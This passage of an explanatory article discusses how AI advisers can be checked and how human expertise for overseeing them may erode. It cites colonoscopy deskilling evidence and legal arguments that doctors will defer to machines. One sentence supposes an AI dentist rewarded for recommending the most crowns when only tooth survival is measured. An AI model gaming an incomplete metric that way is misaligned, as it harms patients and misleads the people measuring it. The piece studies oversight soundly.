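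| The question | The most useful check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the arithmetic in my pension forecast right? | A computer-checked calculation | Unrealistic assumptions about returns |
| Does my lease allow this rent increase? | A debate with quotations from the lease | A point that neither side raises |
| Does this tooth need a crown? | Results from thousands of similar patients | Something unusual about this patient |
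| Which fund should I hold until I retire? | Savers' returns over many years | Any fault that takes longer to appear than the model stays in use |
| Should a country go to war? | Debate, for want of anything better | Almost anything, since nobody can rerun the decision |

How much results reveal about an AI adviser also depends on what is measured. A health service that records whether teeth last but not what treatment costs would reward the AI dentist that recommends the most crowns.

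### How human checkers could disappear

Human experts can still catch many of AI's mistakes, but they may lose that ability before anything else can replace it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, points out that people learn to supervise a system by doing the work that the system takes over. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

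Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. Without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign the AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop.

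The law could speed up the loss. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), argue that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, American malpractice law will require doctors to use them. A doctor who then follows a mistaken machine has a good defence, but one who wrongly overrides it takes a serious risk, because the patient's lawyer can point to the machine's better record.

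Suppose a machine makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 95% of patients and a doctor for 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 18.5% of patients, and the machine is right in 77% of those disagreements. A doctor who worries about lawsuits will therefore always defer to it. But the machine misdiagnoses five patients in every hundred, and she would have been right about roughly four of them. If she always defers, those patients get the wrong diagnosis, and nobody learns that her judgement was useful.

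Hospitals would then have less reason to employ and train such doctors. Froomkin and colleagues also worry about the data that later machines will learn from. If a machine consistently misdiagnoses a set of symptoms and every doctor follows its diagnosis, the records may contain no examples of the treatment that would have worked better, and so no results to compare with those of the machine's advice.

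They propose that the legal standard of care should require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. Doctors could, for example, record their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, much as the Swedish radiologists had to finish reading a mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. This would keep doctors in practice and make their opinions more independent, but patients or insurers would have to pay for both the doctor and the machine. And once the machine is much better than doctors, a doctor with real power to overrule it will sometimes harm a patient by overruling a correct diagnosis.
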